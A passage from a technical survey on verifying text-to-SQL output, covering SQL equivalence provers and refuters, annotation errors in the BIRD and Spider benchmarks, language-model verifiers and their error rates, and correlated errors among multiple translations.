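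UDP applies foreign keys as rewriting steps, and the rewriting never ends if two tables refer to each other. QED instead gives the solver each foreign key as a single logical statement to use when needed.

### What each prover covers

The table gives the coverage and results of four provers as their developers reported them.

| Prover | Semantics | SQL covered | Constraints | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
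| Cosette, Chu and colleagues | Bag | Joins, correlated subqueries, outer joins, aggregates | None described | 17 of 23 rewriting rules without help |
| SPES, Zhou and colleagues | Bag | Joins, filters, UNION ALL, outer joins, GROUP BY, DISTINCT | Two rules for primary keys | 95 of 232 Calcite pairs |
| SQLSolver, Ding and colleagues | Bag; list if the ORDER BY clauses match | As SPES, plus INTERSECT and the meaning of SUM, COUNT, AVG, MIN and MAX | Uniqueness and NOT NULL in a worked example | 232 of 232 Calcite pairs; 114 of 127 Spark SQL pairs |
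| QED, Wang and colleagues | Bag | Joins, filters, UNION ALL, EXCEPT, GROUP BY, DISTINCT; other operations as black boxes | Primary keys, foreign keys, CHECK | 299 of 444 Calcite pairs; 979 of 1,287 CockroachDB pairs |

The provers cannot be ranked by the share of pairs each proved, because their test sets differ. QED was tested on 444 Calcite pairs, SPES and SQLSolver were tested on 232, and the other test sets differ altogether. Almost all the pairs come from the rules of query optimisers, which change queries systematically, whereas two independent translations of a question may differ in less regular ways. In an industrial trial on real-world queries, QED could not verify any of the rewrites that language models had proposed.

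### How constraints change the verdict

Candidates A and B become equivalent if the shop declares orders.customer_id unique. To prove this, let the multiplicity n(k) be the number of qualifying orders that join to the customer with id k. A returns the sum of n(k) over all ids, and B returns the sum of ‖n(k)‖. The declaration limits each customer to one order, so every n(k) is 0 or 1. Then n(k) equals ‖n(k)‖, and the sums agree. Without the declaration, n(k) can be 2 and the proof fails.

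An agent should therefore give the prover the constraints that the database enforces and record them with the verdict. If it adds "one order per customer" only because that holds in today's data, the proof stops applying when a customer places a second order. Leaving out a real constraint is also a mistake. Without the foreign key, for instance, B and C can return different results, so no sound prover can prove them equivalent.

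*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* gives an exact test for conjunctive queries that mix DISTINCT with ordinary counting. Two such queries are equivalent if and only if each can be mapped onto the other. A mapping must preserve the tables, constants and output columns, and send different counted columns to different counted columns. Of the two VIP queries, V2 counts customer ids and V1 counts nothing, so V2 cannot be mapped onto V1 and the queries are not equivalent. If name were the key of customers, each name would determine a single id, so the id would create no extra copies. The mappings would then exist and the queries would be equivalent. When the keys and foreign keys meet the theorem's conditions, this test decides equivalence without searching through databases.

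### When a proof attempt fails

Two queries may be equivalent even if a prover fails to prove it. SPES could not prove 25 of the pairs it processed, and all 25 were equivalent. SQLSolver proves queries with ORDER BY only if it can match their sorting clauses by column and limit, so it may reject two queries that sort the same rows in the same order by different expressions. Ding and colleagues describe such queries as "not equivalent" when no match exists, but *Bound to be Complete* notes that this failure does not show that the queries differ. SPES also returns only yes or no. An agent should record a "no" from either tool as "not proved".

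Two queries are shown to be inequivalent only by a database on which they return different results, so a prover needs a refuter, a program that searches for such a database. The QED project provides a separate program for each job. Cosette does both jobs. It first uses a solver to search for a counterexample, and if none appears within a time limit, it attempts a proof. If the proof gets stuck on an intermediate claim, Cosette uses the solver to try to disprove that claim.

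Chu and colleagues tested this combination on the COUNT bug, a well-known faulty optimisation. The original query finds parts whose stock equals their number of early shipments. The optimised version counts early shipments by part, then joins the counts to the parts. A part with no early shipments has no group to count, so the join drops it even if its stock is zero and the original query would return it. Cosette's counterexample contained such a part. The refuter found differences for all 17 inequivalent pairs in the evaluation.

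Newer refuters are fast enough to run first every time. *Bound to be Complete* reports that SQLution separated 191 of 271 inequivalent query pairs from Spider with one distinct row per table, and 269 with up to four. The last two pairs needed a limit of ten. SQLution's median time was 8 milliseconds on the inequivalent Spider pairs that both it and Polygon supported.

An agent could combine the tools in this order:

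1. Run a random search such as SQLWitness on the real database system, then a bounded search such as SQLution or VeriEQL. If either finds a difference, run both queries on that database to confirm it, and stop.
2. If neither does, give the same queries and constraints to a prover. If it succeeds, record the pair as equivalent under those constraints.
3. Otherwise, record the result as unknown, along with the largest search completed.

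If a prover reports that two queries are equivalent but they return different results on a real database, the prover's model of SQL may not match that system. For example, SQLSolver defines an average as the number that gives the sum when multiplied by the count. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but SQL Server returns 20 as the average of the integers 20 and 21, and 20 × 2 is not 41. A proof that relies on this definition may therefore not hold on SQL Server. When a proof conflicts with actual results, the agent should first rule out ties and violated constraints, then trust the results from the system that will run the query.

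### Language models as judges

A language model will produce a verdict on any two queries, including those with window functions or product-specific syntax that provers reject. Fuheng Zhao and colleagues tested how well models judge equivalence in *LLM-SQL-Solver* (2023). With one prompt, they had the model work through both queries on a small database and then change the data to look for a difference. With another, they had it explain both queries and decide whether their logic differed significantly, which is a looser standard than equivalence. They found the approach promising, but the models still made mistakes. The results come from 2023 models, so they don't establish error rates for current ones.

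More recent work often has a language model propose a query and another tool check equivalence. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) used a language model to alter one query in each of the 127 Spark SQL pairs so that the two would no longer be equivalent, then confirmed this for every pair with a counterexample. The paper also describes GenRewrite, which uses a language model to write faster versions of queries and gives it counterexamples to help it correct faulty ones. The industrial study in which roughly a third of the proposed rewrites returned different results shows why such checks are needed. However, that figure measures how well models rewrite queries, and they might do better or worse at judging whether two existing queries are equivalent.

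Even an accurate judge accepts some wrong rewrites. Suppose 100 of 300 rewrites are wrong, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It would accept 190 correct rewrites and 10 wrong ones, so one in twenty accepted rewrites would be wrong. Asking the same model again may not help much, because it can repeat the same mistake, such as failing to account for NOT IN returning nothing when the list contains a NULL.

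If the model says two queries are equivalent, that is not a proof, because its answer contains no steps that can be checked, and a persuasive explanation can miss the one database on which the queries differ. It is easier to test the model's claim that the queries are not equivalent. The agent can ask for a database on which they return different results, load it with the schema's constraints enabled, and run both queries. If the results differ, the queries are not equivalent, whatever the model's reasoning was.

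To turn a "yes" into a proof, the agent can ask the model to write the steps for a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal argument. People supplied these steps for the six rewriting rules that Cosette could not prove alone. A language model could write them instead, and a wrong step would fail the check. But trusted software, not the model, has to translate the SQL into the statement to be proved. Otherwise, the model could give a valid proof about two expressions that do not match the queries.

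## Checking the reference query itself

Suppose the shop had approved candidate A, which counts orders, as the correct translation of the manager's question about customers. Ada's two orders would then show that B differs from the reference, and an agent would reject B even though it is the correct query. If the agent rewrote A in a different form, a prover could show that the two versions agree on every legal database, and the manager would get a wrong count even though the proof was valid.

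People who write reference queries often work from a short question and a schema they don't know well. In text-to-SQL benchmarks, their mistakes are common enough to change which system ranks first.

### Kinds of fault

Some reference queries return wrong answers even on the database they were written for. Alrashed and colleagues give an example from KaggleDBQA, a benchmark built on eight databases from the data science site Kaggle. The question asks how many acres burned in NC (North Carolina) in 2006, but the reference query selects the rows for NY. A system that answers correctly gets a different total, so it fails on execution accuracy.

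Other reference queries return the right answer by accident. One BIRD question asks how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia. The reference uses COUNT(city), while a model's query used COUNT(DISTINCT city). Both return the same number because each city in Orange County has one row. Loudoun County has 36 rows but only 16 different cities, so the reference's method would return 36 there, which is the same fault as candidate A's.

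Alrashed and colleagues argue that giving the right answer for Orange County, the only county in the question, doesn't make the reference query correct, because a query containing only the expected number would then be correct too. Their argument is especially strong for a company's stored queries, which people reuse for other counties and rerun after the data changes.

The third kind of reference query encodes one reading of an ambiguous question. For example, one benchmark question asks for the most popular state "in terms of commodities distribution", which could mean the state with the most records or the one with the largest volume of goods. A system that picks a different reading from the reference is marked wrong.

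Faults that the supplied data hides can be hard to see even in a short query. Klopfenstein and colleagues describe a BIRD question that asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal anti-ribonuclear protein level. The database stores the results of this blood test as text in a column called rnp. These are the conditions in the reference and in a generated query:

```sql
-- Reference
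WHERE rnp != '-' OR '+-'

-- Generated query
WHERE NOT rnp IN ('-', '+-')
```

The annotator evidently meant to exclude both '-' and '+-'. But SQL parses the first condition as two separate tests, rnp != '-' and the bare string '+-'. SQLite evaluates that string as false as a condition, so the second test has no effect.

| Value of rnp | rnp != '-' | '+-' alone | Reference keeps the row | Generated query keeps the row |
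|---|---|---|---|---|
| '-' | false | false | no | no |
| '+-' | true | false | yes | no |
| any other text | true | false | yes | yes |

The reference query and the generated query both return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's data. SpotIt's solver found a database on which they give different results. It contains one patient, whose result is '+-', and the reference query returns that patient's birth date while the generated query returns nothing. None of the ten systems in the study wrote a query equivalent to this reference.

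Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, classify faults by cause:

- **The query doesn't match the wording.** A question asks for values strictly between two limits, but the reference uses BETWEEN, which includes the limits.
- **The annotator misunderstood the data or schema.** Several questions about schools need a filter that separates schools from school districts. The references omit it, because the schema's description labels the column "unuseful".
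- **The domain knowledge is wrong.** A note supplied with one question equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten.
- **The question is ambiguous.** One asks for a doctor's diagnosis, which two different tables record.

Jin and Zhu found 263 faulty examples in a part of BIRD. The most common cause, affecting 152 of them, was a misunderstanding of the data or schema. A reviewer who reads only the question and the SQL could easily miss these errors.

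### Three audits

Jin and Zhu examined all 498 different questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, which BIRD's developers chose from their development set. They also examined all 121 questions with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 that runs on the Snowflake data platform. An AI agent ran trial queries on each database and reported suspected faults. Two researchers independently checked every example it flagged, and all four members of the team discussed any disagreements. The team then looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in each database and added the errors that an earlier audit of Mini-Dev had found.

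They counted an example as faulty if it had any of the four problems. By this definition, 263 of 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%) were faulty. The definition is broad enough to include seven Spider examples where the question didn't mention that answers had to omit quotation marks. But the agent had flagged only 138 of the 161 errors known from the earlier audit, so it probably missed other faults too.

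Klopfenstein and colleagues randomly sampled 50 queries generated by one system, CSC-SQL. Each had passed BIRD's official test but returned different results from the reference query on a database that SpotIt found. The main cause of the disagreement was a faulty reference in more than half of these cases, a wrong candidate query in 26%, and an ambiguous question in 10%. The researchers also inspected 36 questions on which all ten systems had passed the official test but differed from the reference on some other database. The reference was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in only two.

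Alrashed and colleagues started with 1,067 reference queries from BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA that one of their verifiers had rejected when given no other query. They divided these into six groups, by benchmark and by whether the verifier had accepted a model's query for the same question, and examined 15 from each group by hand.

| Benchmark | Verdict on the model's query | Rejected references | Faulty in sample of 15 | Estimated faulty |
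|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Accepted | 172 | 14 | 161 |
| BIRD | Rejected | 404 | 7 | 189 |
| Spider | Accepted | 163 | 15 | 163 |
| Spider | Rejected | 271 | 7 | 126 |
| KaggleDBQA | Accepted | 23 | 14 | 21 |
| KaggleDBQA | Rejected | 34 | 6 | 14 |

Each estimate is the group's size multiplied by the faulty share of its sample, for example 172 × 14/15 for the first row. The estimates add up to about 674 faulty references, with a 99% confidence interval of 359 to 910. Of the 63 faulty references in the samples, 42 had incorrect SQL, 19 belonged to ambiguous questions and two returned extra columns. The estimated total is a lower bound for the three benchmarks, because nobody examined the references that the verifier had accepted.

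### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Jin and Zhu's 52.8% is a share of all examples in BIRD Mini-Dev. The figures from Klopfenstein and colleagues are shares of cases where two queries had already disagreed. The 63 faulty references out of 90 come from a group that a verifier had already rejected, and the sample gave small groups the same weight as large ones.

Selection alone can produce very different fault rates. Suppose 20 of 100 references are faulty, and a verifier rejects 25 references, including 15 of the faulty ones. Then 60% of the rejected references are faulty, compared with 20% of the whole set. The average of the two, 40%, isn't the fault rate of either group.

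Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's development set, which provides the most useful figure for the set as a whole. They changed 48 examples, including the SQL in 41. Given the sample size, the share of all examples that need some correction is plausibly between 38% and 58%. Alrashed and colleagues estimate that about 349 of BIRD's 1,534 questions have faulty references. That share is much lower but doesn't contradict Jin and Zhu's result, since it covers only rejected references.

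### What the corrections did to the rankings

Jin and Zhu ran 16 open-source systems on those 100 examples before and after correcting them. Twelve scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh.

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The systems' ranking on the 100 uncorrected examples had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set, so the sample represented the benchmark well. Their rankings on the uncorrected and corrected versions of the sample had a correlation of only 0.32. Two unrelated rankings of 16 systems could easily have a correlation of that size by chance.

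Missing DISTINCTs explain part of the change. CHESS gained 12 points from examples in which only the reference SQL had changed, and in five of those examples the old reference lacked a DISTINCT inside COUNT. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two points because it had left out DISTINCT in the same places as the annotators, so its incorrect queries had matched the old references and been marked correct.

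The new ranking is not definitive either. Each question is worth a percentage point, so a few questions can move a system several places. The corrections also made some questions clearer, which changed the task. When Jin and Zhu manually corrected the SQL but not the questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after full correction.

### What leaderboard scores can support

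In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 led BIRD with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* reports a more recent top score of 82% and says GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can reach the mid-80s. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on BIRD, according to its paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. At the end of May 2026, the top three systems on the *Spider 2.0* leaderboard for the Snowflake version scored 90.31%, 86.28% and 84.10%.

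These scores measure only agreement with the references, so a system's true accuracy could be higher or lower. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 294 development questions that CSC-SQL and at least eight of the other nine systems had failed. They speculated that if the references were to blame, even a perfect system might not score much above 80% on that set. Later scores above 80% do not rule out faulty references, because a system can match one by making the same mistake. BIRD keeps its test questions hidden, so outsiders cannot audit the references for those questions.

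The Spider 2.0 scores raise a similar doubt. The leading system scored 90.31% on 547 questions, so it missed 53, but Jin and Zhu found 76 faulty examples among 121 of those questions. If all 76 still had wrong expected answers, the system must have matched at least 23 of those wrong answers. The real number may be smaller, since some faults don't change the result and the benchmark's maintainers revised the reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu's audit. The maintainers have also published the expected answers to all the questions, so a model could have seen them in training.

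Correcting errors in a benchmark can change a system's score even when the system stays the same. After BIRD's developers corrected errors in the development set in 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%.

A rise from below 50% to above 80% is too large to be explained by these problems alone, so it shows real progress. But a lead of two or three points is not a good reason to choose one system over another, and a score of 82% does not mean that the manager's next answer has an 82% chance of being right. A company would learn more from testing systems on a smaller set of its own questions, using reference queries it has audited.

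### Auditing a store of approved queries

A company that keeps approved queries can audit them in six steps.

1. **Keep the context with each query.** Store the question, the definitions the query relies on, the schema version and the name of the person who approved it. Compare questions that share a query. In an audit of all 11,840 examples in the original Spider, Sabadosh and Kotsovsky (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment*, found at least 21 doubtful questions for which another question with the same reference stated the condition more clearly. Some rewordings had dropped a year or a comparison.
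2. **Run cheap automatic checks.** Execute every query and look for joins without a working condition, NOT IN over columns that allow NULL, and broken foreign keys in the data. On Spider, such checks took about 20 milliseconds per query. They found 17 faulty joins, one of which returned 18,228 players instead of 13, although all but three of the 11,840 queries ran without error.
3. **Look for disagreements.** Ask a model to translate the question without seeing the stored query, then search for a database on which the two queries differ. An agent that investigates the stored query directly can find other faults. Jin and Zhu's agent cost $0.44 per BIRD example, and people confirmed 228 of the 274 examples it flagged.
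4. **Have two people judge each flagged query separately.** They should write a corrected version and run both on the real data. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky distinguish between a query that returns wrong rows now and one that could do so on other data. The first may already have misled someone, so it is more urgent. If the question has several reasonable readings, the reviewers should record it as ambiguous.
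5. **Correct the faulty part and keep the counterexample.** The fault may be in the question, the schema description or the SQL. One BIRD reference looks for the slowest lap in the French Grand Prix by sorting times stored as text, which puts "11:00.365" before "2:05.000". The original data did not expose this mistake, so Jin and Zhu added a lap of just over 11 minutes.
6. **Check a random sample of the queries that nothing flagged.** This is the only way to estimate what the earlier steps missed.

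Suppose a store has 500 queries and the checks flag 80, of which reviewers confirm 50 as faulty. They then examine 60 of the other 420 and find three more. That is 5% of the sample, which suggests about 21 faulty queries among the 420 and 71 in the whole store. If they had found none, up to about 5% of the unflagged queries could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

### When models agree that a reference is wrong

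Replacing a stored query whenever several models contradict it could save a company's reviewers time, but it would also introduce errors. Of the 36 references that all ten systems contradicted, 31 were faulty, two were correct, and three belonged to ambiguous questions. Automatic replacement would have swapped the two correct references for wrong queries and chosen a reading for each ambiguous question. The ten systems were also not fully independent. They included two versions of CSC-SQL and two of GenaSQL, and at least three used models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family.

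Sabadosh and Kotsovsky tested agreement between models more directly by asking GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every reference query in Spider. They then checked by hand a random 212 of the 1,132 references that both models had called incorrect. They confirmed 130 (61%) as incorrect. Another 59 had lesser faults, such as a missing DISTINCT, 16 had ambiguous questions, and seven were false alarms. A shared verdict of "incorrect" was therefore a good reason to inspect a reference, but not enough to justify replacing it.

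Models can also make the same mistake because they lack the same information. Both models called five questions about football players unanswerable because the prompt left out a file explaining that the column HS meant training hours. A third model with the same prompt would probably have made the same error. Both also accepted a reference query that returns NULL because its search text is capitalised differently from the data. Running the query would have revealed this fault.

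Human reviewers make mistakes too. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky rechecked 16 Spider examples that an earlier audit had marked invalid, and they judged three of them correct. A company should therefore record the reason and supporting data for each decision so that someone can reverse it later if it proves wrong.

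## Checking a query when there is no reference

Even a well-audited store of approved queries doesn't help with a question nobody has asked before. Any check on the query's meaning then has to start from the user's words.

Alrashed and colleagues built and compared three verifiers for queries that have no reference. Each takes a question, a schema and a candidate query, and accepts or rejects the candidate. All three use a language model in a fresh session, without the reasoning that produced the candidate, because a model given its own earlier reasoning tends to overlook the flaws in it.

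### Three verifiers

The simplest method is direct critique, in which the model is given the question, the schema and the candidate query, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". Alrashed and colleagues took their prompt from TrustSQL, an earlier project on when text-to-SQL systems should decline to answer. A model that checks the join in candidate A will find that COUNT(*) counts orders, but the method doesn't require this check, and A looks like a reasonable translation of the question.

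The round trip translates the query back into English. One model call gets the candidate and the schema, but not the user's question, and writes the question that the query seems to answer. A second call scores the similarity of the two questions from 1 to 5, and the verifier accepts a score of 4 or 5. A careful translation of A would be "How many completed orders over 100 have customers placed?", which differs from the manager's question about customers. But a careless first call might write "How many customers have completed orders over 100?", which corrects the query's mistake, so the second call can't detect it. Hiding the user's question from the first call makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

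Synthetic execution tests the candidate on small databases that the model invents. The model also predicts the right answer for each database, and the verifier rejects the candidate if its result differs from the prediction. The model can write the data first and then work out the answer, or choose the answer first and write data to fit it. Suppose it chooses the answer 2 for the manager's question. The simplest matching data has one completed order over 100 for Ada and one for Ben, and on that data A returns 2 and passes. The check catches A only if some customer has a second qualifying order. Alrashed and colleagues therefore ask for several databases per question, which can include duplicates, zeros, NULLs or empty tables. The method assumes that a model can answer a question about a handful of rows more reliably than it can write the SQL.

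### How often the verifiers are wrong

Alrashed and colleagues tested the verifiers on both correct and incorrect queries. They took questions from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, used each reference query as a correct example, and had a strong text-to-SQL system write a second query for the same question. They labelled the second query by execution accuracy, and 41% of the system's BIRD queries and 17% of its Spider queries counted as wrong. These mistakes make a harder test than random errors because they look plausible.

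All the verifiers used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries that a verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct queries that it rejects.

| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 0.775 | 0.062 |
| Round trip | 0.658 | 0.158 |
| Synthetic execution, answer first | 0.595 | 0.169 |
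| Synthetic execution, data first | 0.618 | 0.158 |
| Round trip and synthetic execution must both accept | 0.402 | 0.305 |
| All three must accept | 0.364 | 0.326 |
| Any one of the three may accept | 0.914 | 0.012 |

Direct critique, which many text-to-SQL systems use, accepted more than three quarters of the wrong queries. Requiring all three verifiers to accept rejected 64% of the wrong queries, but also about a third of the correct ones. Adding worked examples to the prompts made the verifiers accept more queries. With examples, the round trip accepted 71.5% of wrong queries and rejected 12.7% of correct ones.

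The combined rates show how often the verifiers miss the same errors. If the round trip and synthetic execution made mistakes independently, both would accept 39% of the wrong queries (0.658 × 0.595). The measured figure is 40%, so their mistakes are nearly independent. The mistakes of direct critique and the round trip overlap more. Both accepted 60% of the wrong queries, compared with the 51% expected if their mistakes were independent. Perhaps this is because both ask a model to compare meanings, while synthetic execution runs the query. An agent with time for two checks should probably make synthetic execution one of them.

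### What gets through

Alrashed and colleagues read 40 joint verdicts from the round trip and synthetic execution, ten of each kind. The wrong queries that passed often had the right joins but left out a column the user requested or loosened a filter. For example, one checked lap times without returning them, and others turned an AND into an OR.

The same slip in candidate B would give `o.status = 'completed' OR o.total > 100`, which counts customers with any completed order, however small, and customers who cancelled a large order. On a model-written database, this query still returns the right result unless the data includes an order that meets only one condition, from a customer with no order that meets both.

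Correct queries failed for less worrying reasons. Some took a maximum where the reference sorted the rows and kept the first, and others excluded blank values when the question didn't require it. The invented data also caused false alarms. For a question about the average height of neutral superheroes, the model used −1 for unknown heights, and the query included those values in the average.

The rates in the table also depend on the benchmarks' references, many of which are faulty. If a verifier rejects a wrong reference, the benchmark records a false rejection. If it accepts a correct candidate that disagrees with a wrong reference, the benchmark records a false acceptance. Using their hand-checked sample of references, Alrashed and colleagues re-estimated the rates for synthetic execution:

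- The false rejection rate falls from 0.169 to about 0.042, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.086.
- The false acceptance rate falls from 0.595 to about 0.412, with an interval of 0.325 to 0.498.

Synthetic execution therefore seems to reject few correct queries, but it still accepts about two in five wrong ones. The correction covers only this verifier, so the corrected rates are not comparable with the uncorrected ones for direct critique or the combinations.

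### Agreement among several translations

An agent can also ask for several translations of the question into SQL and see how many give the same result. Many text-to-SQL systems choose their final query by running all the candidates and keeping one that returns the most common result.

In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) measured how well such agreement predicts whether a query is correct. He had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions and compared several signals by AUROC, the probability that a signal scores a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

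| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Samples that return the same result | 0.613 |
| Samples with identical text | 0.675 |
| One language model judging the query | 0.724 to 0.776 |
| Judges from two providers combined | 0.822 |

A query that runs and returns rows is no more likely to be right than one that doesn't. Agreement among a model's repeated answers helps a little, but it helped least on simple questions, where the answers were often unanimous and wrong. The judges from two providers did well together because their scores correlated at only 0.43, so each caught errors the other missed.

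Newer models give somewhat better figures for agreement. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, sampled five answers per question from GPT-5.1. On Spider, the share of samples that matched the displayed answer predicted whether that answer was right with an AUROC of 0.749. Averaging that share with the model's own confidence in the answer raised the AUROC to 0.837. Adding one answer from another developer's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also improved the ranking. A language model labelled the answers right or wrong in this study, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with Richardson's.

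Voting can also reject a correct query. *SIRIUS-SQL* examined two pools of candidate queries, each from a single generator. For 122 questions in one pool and 100 in the other, the candidates included a correct query but the majority result was wrong.

### Proving that two translations agree

Agreement on one database is weak evidence, so SeQLean, a system by Gadgil and colleagues, tries to prove that two translations, one written for speed and one for readability, return the same rows on every database with the given schema.

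SeQLean uses Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. A check goes through these steps:

1. **Declare the data.** The owners of the database supply the schema and any rules that its rows obey.
2. **Translate the queries.** SeQLean turns each query into a mathematical function from sets of rows to a set of rows.
3. **Look for a difference.** It generates many small random databases, using constants from the queries, and compares the results. If it finds a difference, it shrinks the database and has the kernel confirm that the queries differ on it.
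4. **Try to prove equality.** It runs a series of proof methods, cheapest first. The most general one shows that a row belongs to one result exactly when it belongs to the other.
5. **Ask a language model.** If these methods fail, a model can propose a proof or a counterexample, with up to five attempts. SeQLean keeps a proposal only if Lean accepts it.

The outcome is a proof, a distinguishing database or no verdict. SeQLean's set semantics preserve the difference between A and B, because the joined rows for Ada's two orders have different order ids and so count as two. But they hide other differences, such as the one between the VIP queries V1 and V2, which SeQLean treats as equivalent because they return the same set of names. SeQLean also ignores ORDER BY and doesn't accept LIMIT, so it can't check a query for the five biggest customers.

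#### Declared assumptions

The rules that owners declare in the first step can express much more than a database schema can. For example, an owner might declare that each employee number belongs to one department. Gadgil and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of queries that are equivalent only when a rule of this kind holds. SeQLean proved all 16 pairs equivalent, including six that depend on rules that the constraint languages of other automated checkers cannot express.

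One of the 16 pairs replaces COUNT(DISTINCT id) with COUNT(*), which is valid only if id is unique. Every proof lists the rules it uses. SeQLean can also start from a pool of possible rules, drop them one at a time, and report which ones the proof needs. For each needed rule, it provides a database that violates the rule and makes the two queries return different results. If the manager were told that A and B give the same result only if no customer orders twice, they could reject that assumption without knowing SQL.

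The same method can prove weaker relations, such as that one query's results are all contained in another's. In an example from the paper, voters must be at least 18, so a query for eligible voters should return only people whom a simpler query for adults also returns. For the shop, every customer listed as having a completed order over 100 should also appear in the list of customers with any completed order. A candidate that selected cancelled orders by mistake would fail this test.

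#### What the evaluation covers

Gadgil and colleagues tested SeQLean on two collections of query pairs from earlier research. It settled 112 of 397 pairs from Apache Calcite (28%), all by proof. It also settled 42 of 64 pairs from the research literature (66%), with 27 proofs and 15 counterexamples. The language model contributed three of the proofs and seven of the counterexamples.

Of the unsettled Calcite pairs, 136 used SQL that SeQLean doesn't support, 128 timed out, and no proof method worked on 21. The search also returned 15 counterexamples for Calcite pairs, but none was for the four pairs that are actually inequivalent. Gadgil and colleagues withdrew all 15. They attribute the false counterexamples to errors in SeQLean's translation of the SQL and to the search ignoring the keys each pair declares.

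SeQLean did better than these figures suggest on a handful of pairs of long queries based on Spider 2.0. Lean checked one pair, which reads 30 daily tables, in about 90 seconds. The queries in each pair were independent answers to the same question, which is what an agent would use the system to compare. But Gadgil and colleagues chose answers already validated as correct, so these pairs can't be used to estimate how often two wrong answers agree.

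The paper presents SeQLean as a way to make translation more accurate, but its tests measure only how many pairs it can settle. None of them starts with a set of questions and counts how often a proved pair gives the right answer, so any gain in accuracy is unmeasured. That gain depends on whether wrong translations tend to differ from each other.

### How often two wrong queries agree

Gadgil and colleagues expect wrong translations to differ, but two that share a misreading of the question may not. Suppose that a model takes "a completed order over 100" to mean completed orders worth over 100 in total. Asked for a fast query and then a readable one, it might write these:

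```sql
-- Candidate E
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM (SELECT customer_id FROM orders
      WHERE status = 'completed'
      GROUP BY customer_id HAVING SUM(total) > 100) t;

-- Candidate F
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers c
WHERE (SELECT SUM(o.total) FROM orders o
       WHERE o.customer_id = c.id
         AND o.status = 'completed') > 100;
```

The queries look quite different, but they are equivalent if every order belongs to a customer. If Ada has two completed orders for 60 each, both queries return 1, but the manager meant single orders and expects 0. The two prompts changed how the model wrote the SQL but didn't change how it interpreted the question.

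Misleading data can also cause a shared error. Venkat and Anjali describe a query that uses the location column to count an organisation's sites in one state. It returns 2, but the true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the site codes. The example is illustrative, though they say it follows a pattern they have met in practice. Every translation that relies on the column's name would make the same mistake, so a valid proof that the translations agree would not reveal it.

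Richardson provides the closest measurement for SQL, because he compared queries by their text, and queries with identical text are equivalent without any proof. He found no level of textual agreement, even the strongest, at which less than 40% of the answers were wrong. The samples came from an older model with a single prompt, and faulty BIRD references must account for some of the apparent errors. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong translations rarely coincide.

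Software engineers have studied the same problem for decades. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 115 such cases. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially difficult or ambiguous.

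Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Checking one translation against another is likewise worth doing, but an agent shouldn't estimate the remaining risk by multiplying their error rates.

Using different models reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Failures varied more when the programs came from different models, but the programs still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often,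 but so did models that were individually more accurate, so choosing a stronger second model doesn't necessarily make its errors more independent.

Agreement between two translators is less reliable when their errors are correlated. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about four questions, and their wrong queries are equivalent on perhaps one of those. They then agree on 65 questions and are wrong on one of them. If each is still wrong on 20 questions but both are wrong on 12 of the same ones, with equivalent queries on eight of those, they agree on 80 questions and are wrong on eight. The share of agreed answers that are correct falls from 98% to 90%.

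### Choosing among candidates with VeriPIE

*VeriPIE* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses several kinds of check to choose among candidate queries instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. A language model writes eight candidates directly in SQL and eight as step-by-step plans in a simple language called QuerySketch. Each step of a plan names its inputs and the columns it produces. A checker written in Lean checks whether the columns exist and the types fit. If they don't, the model gets a description of the fault and one chance to repair the plan. VeriPIE then converts the valid plans to SQL.

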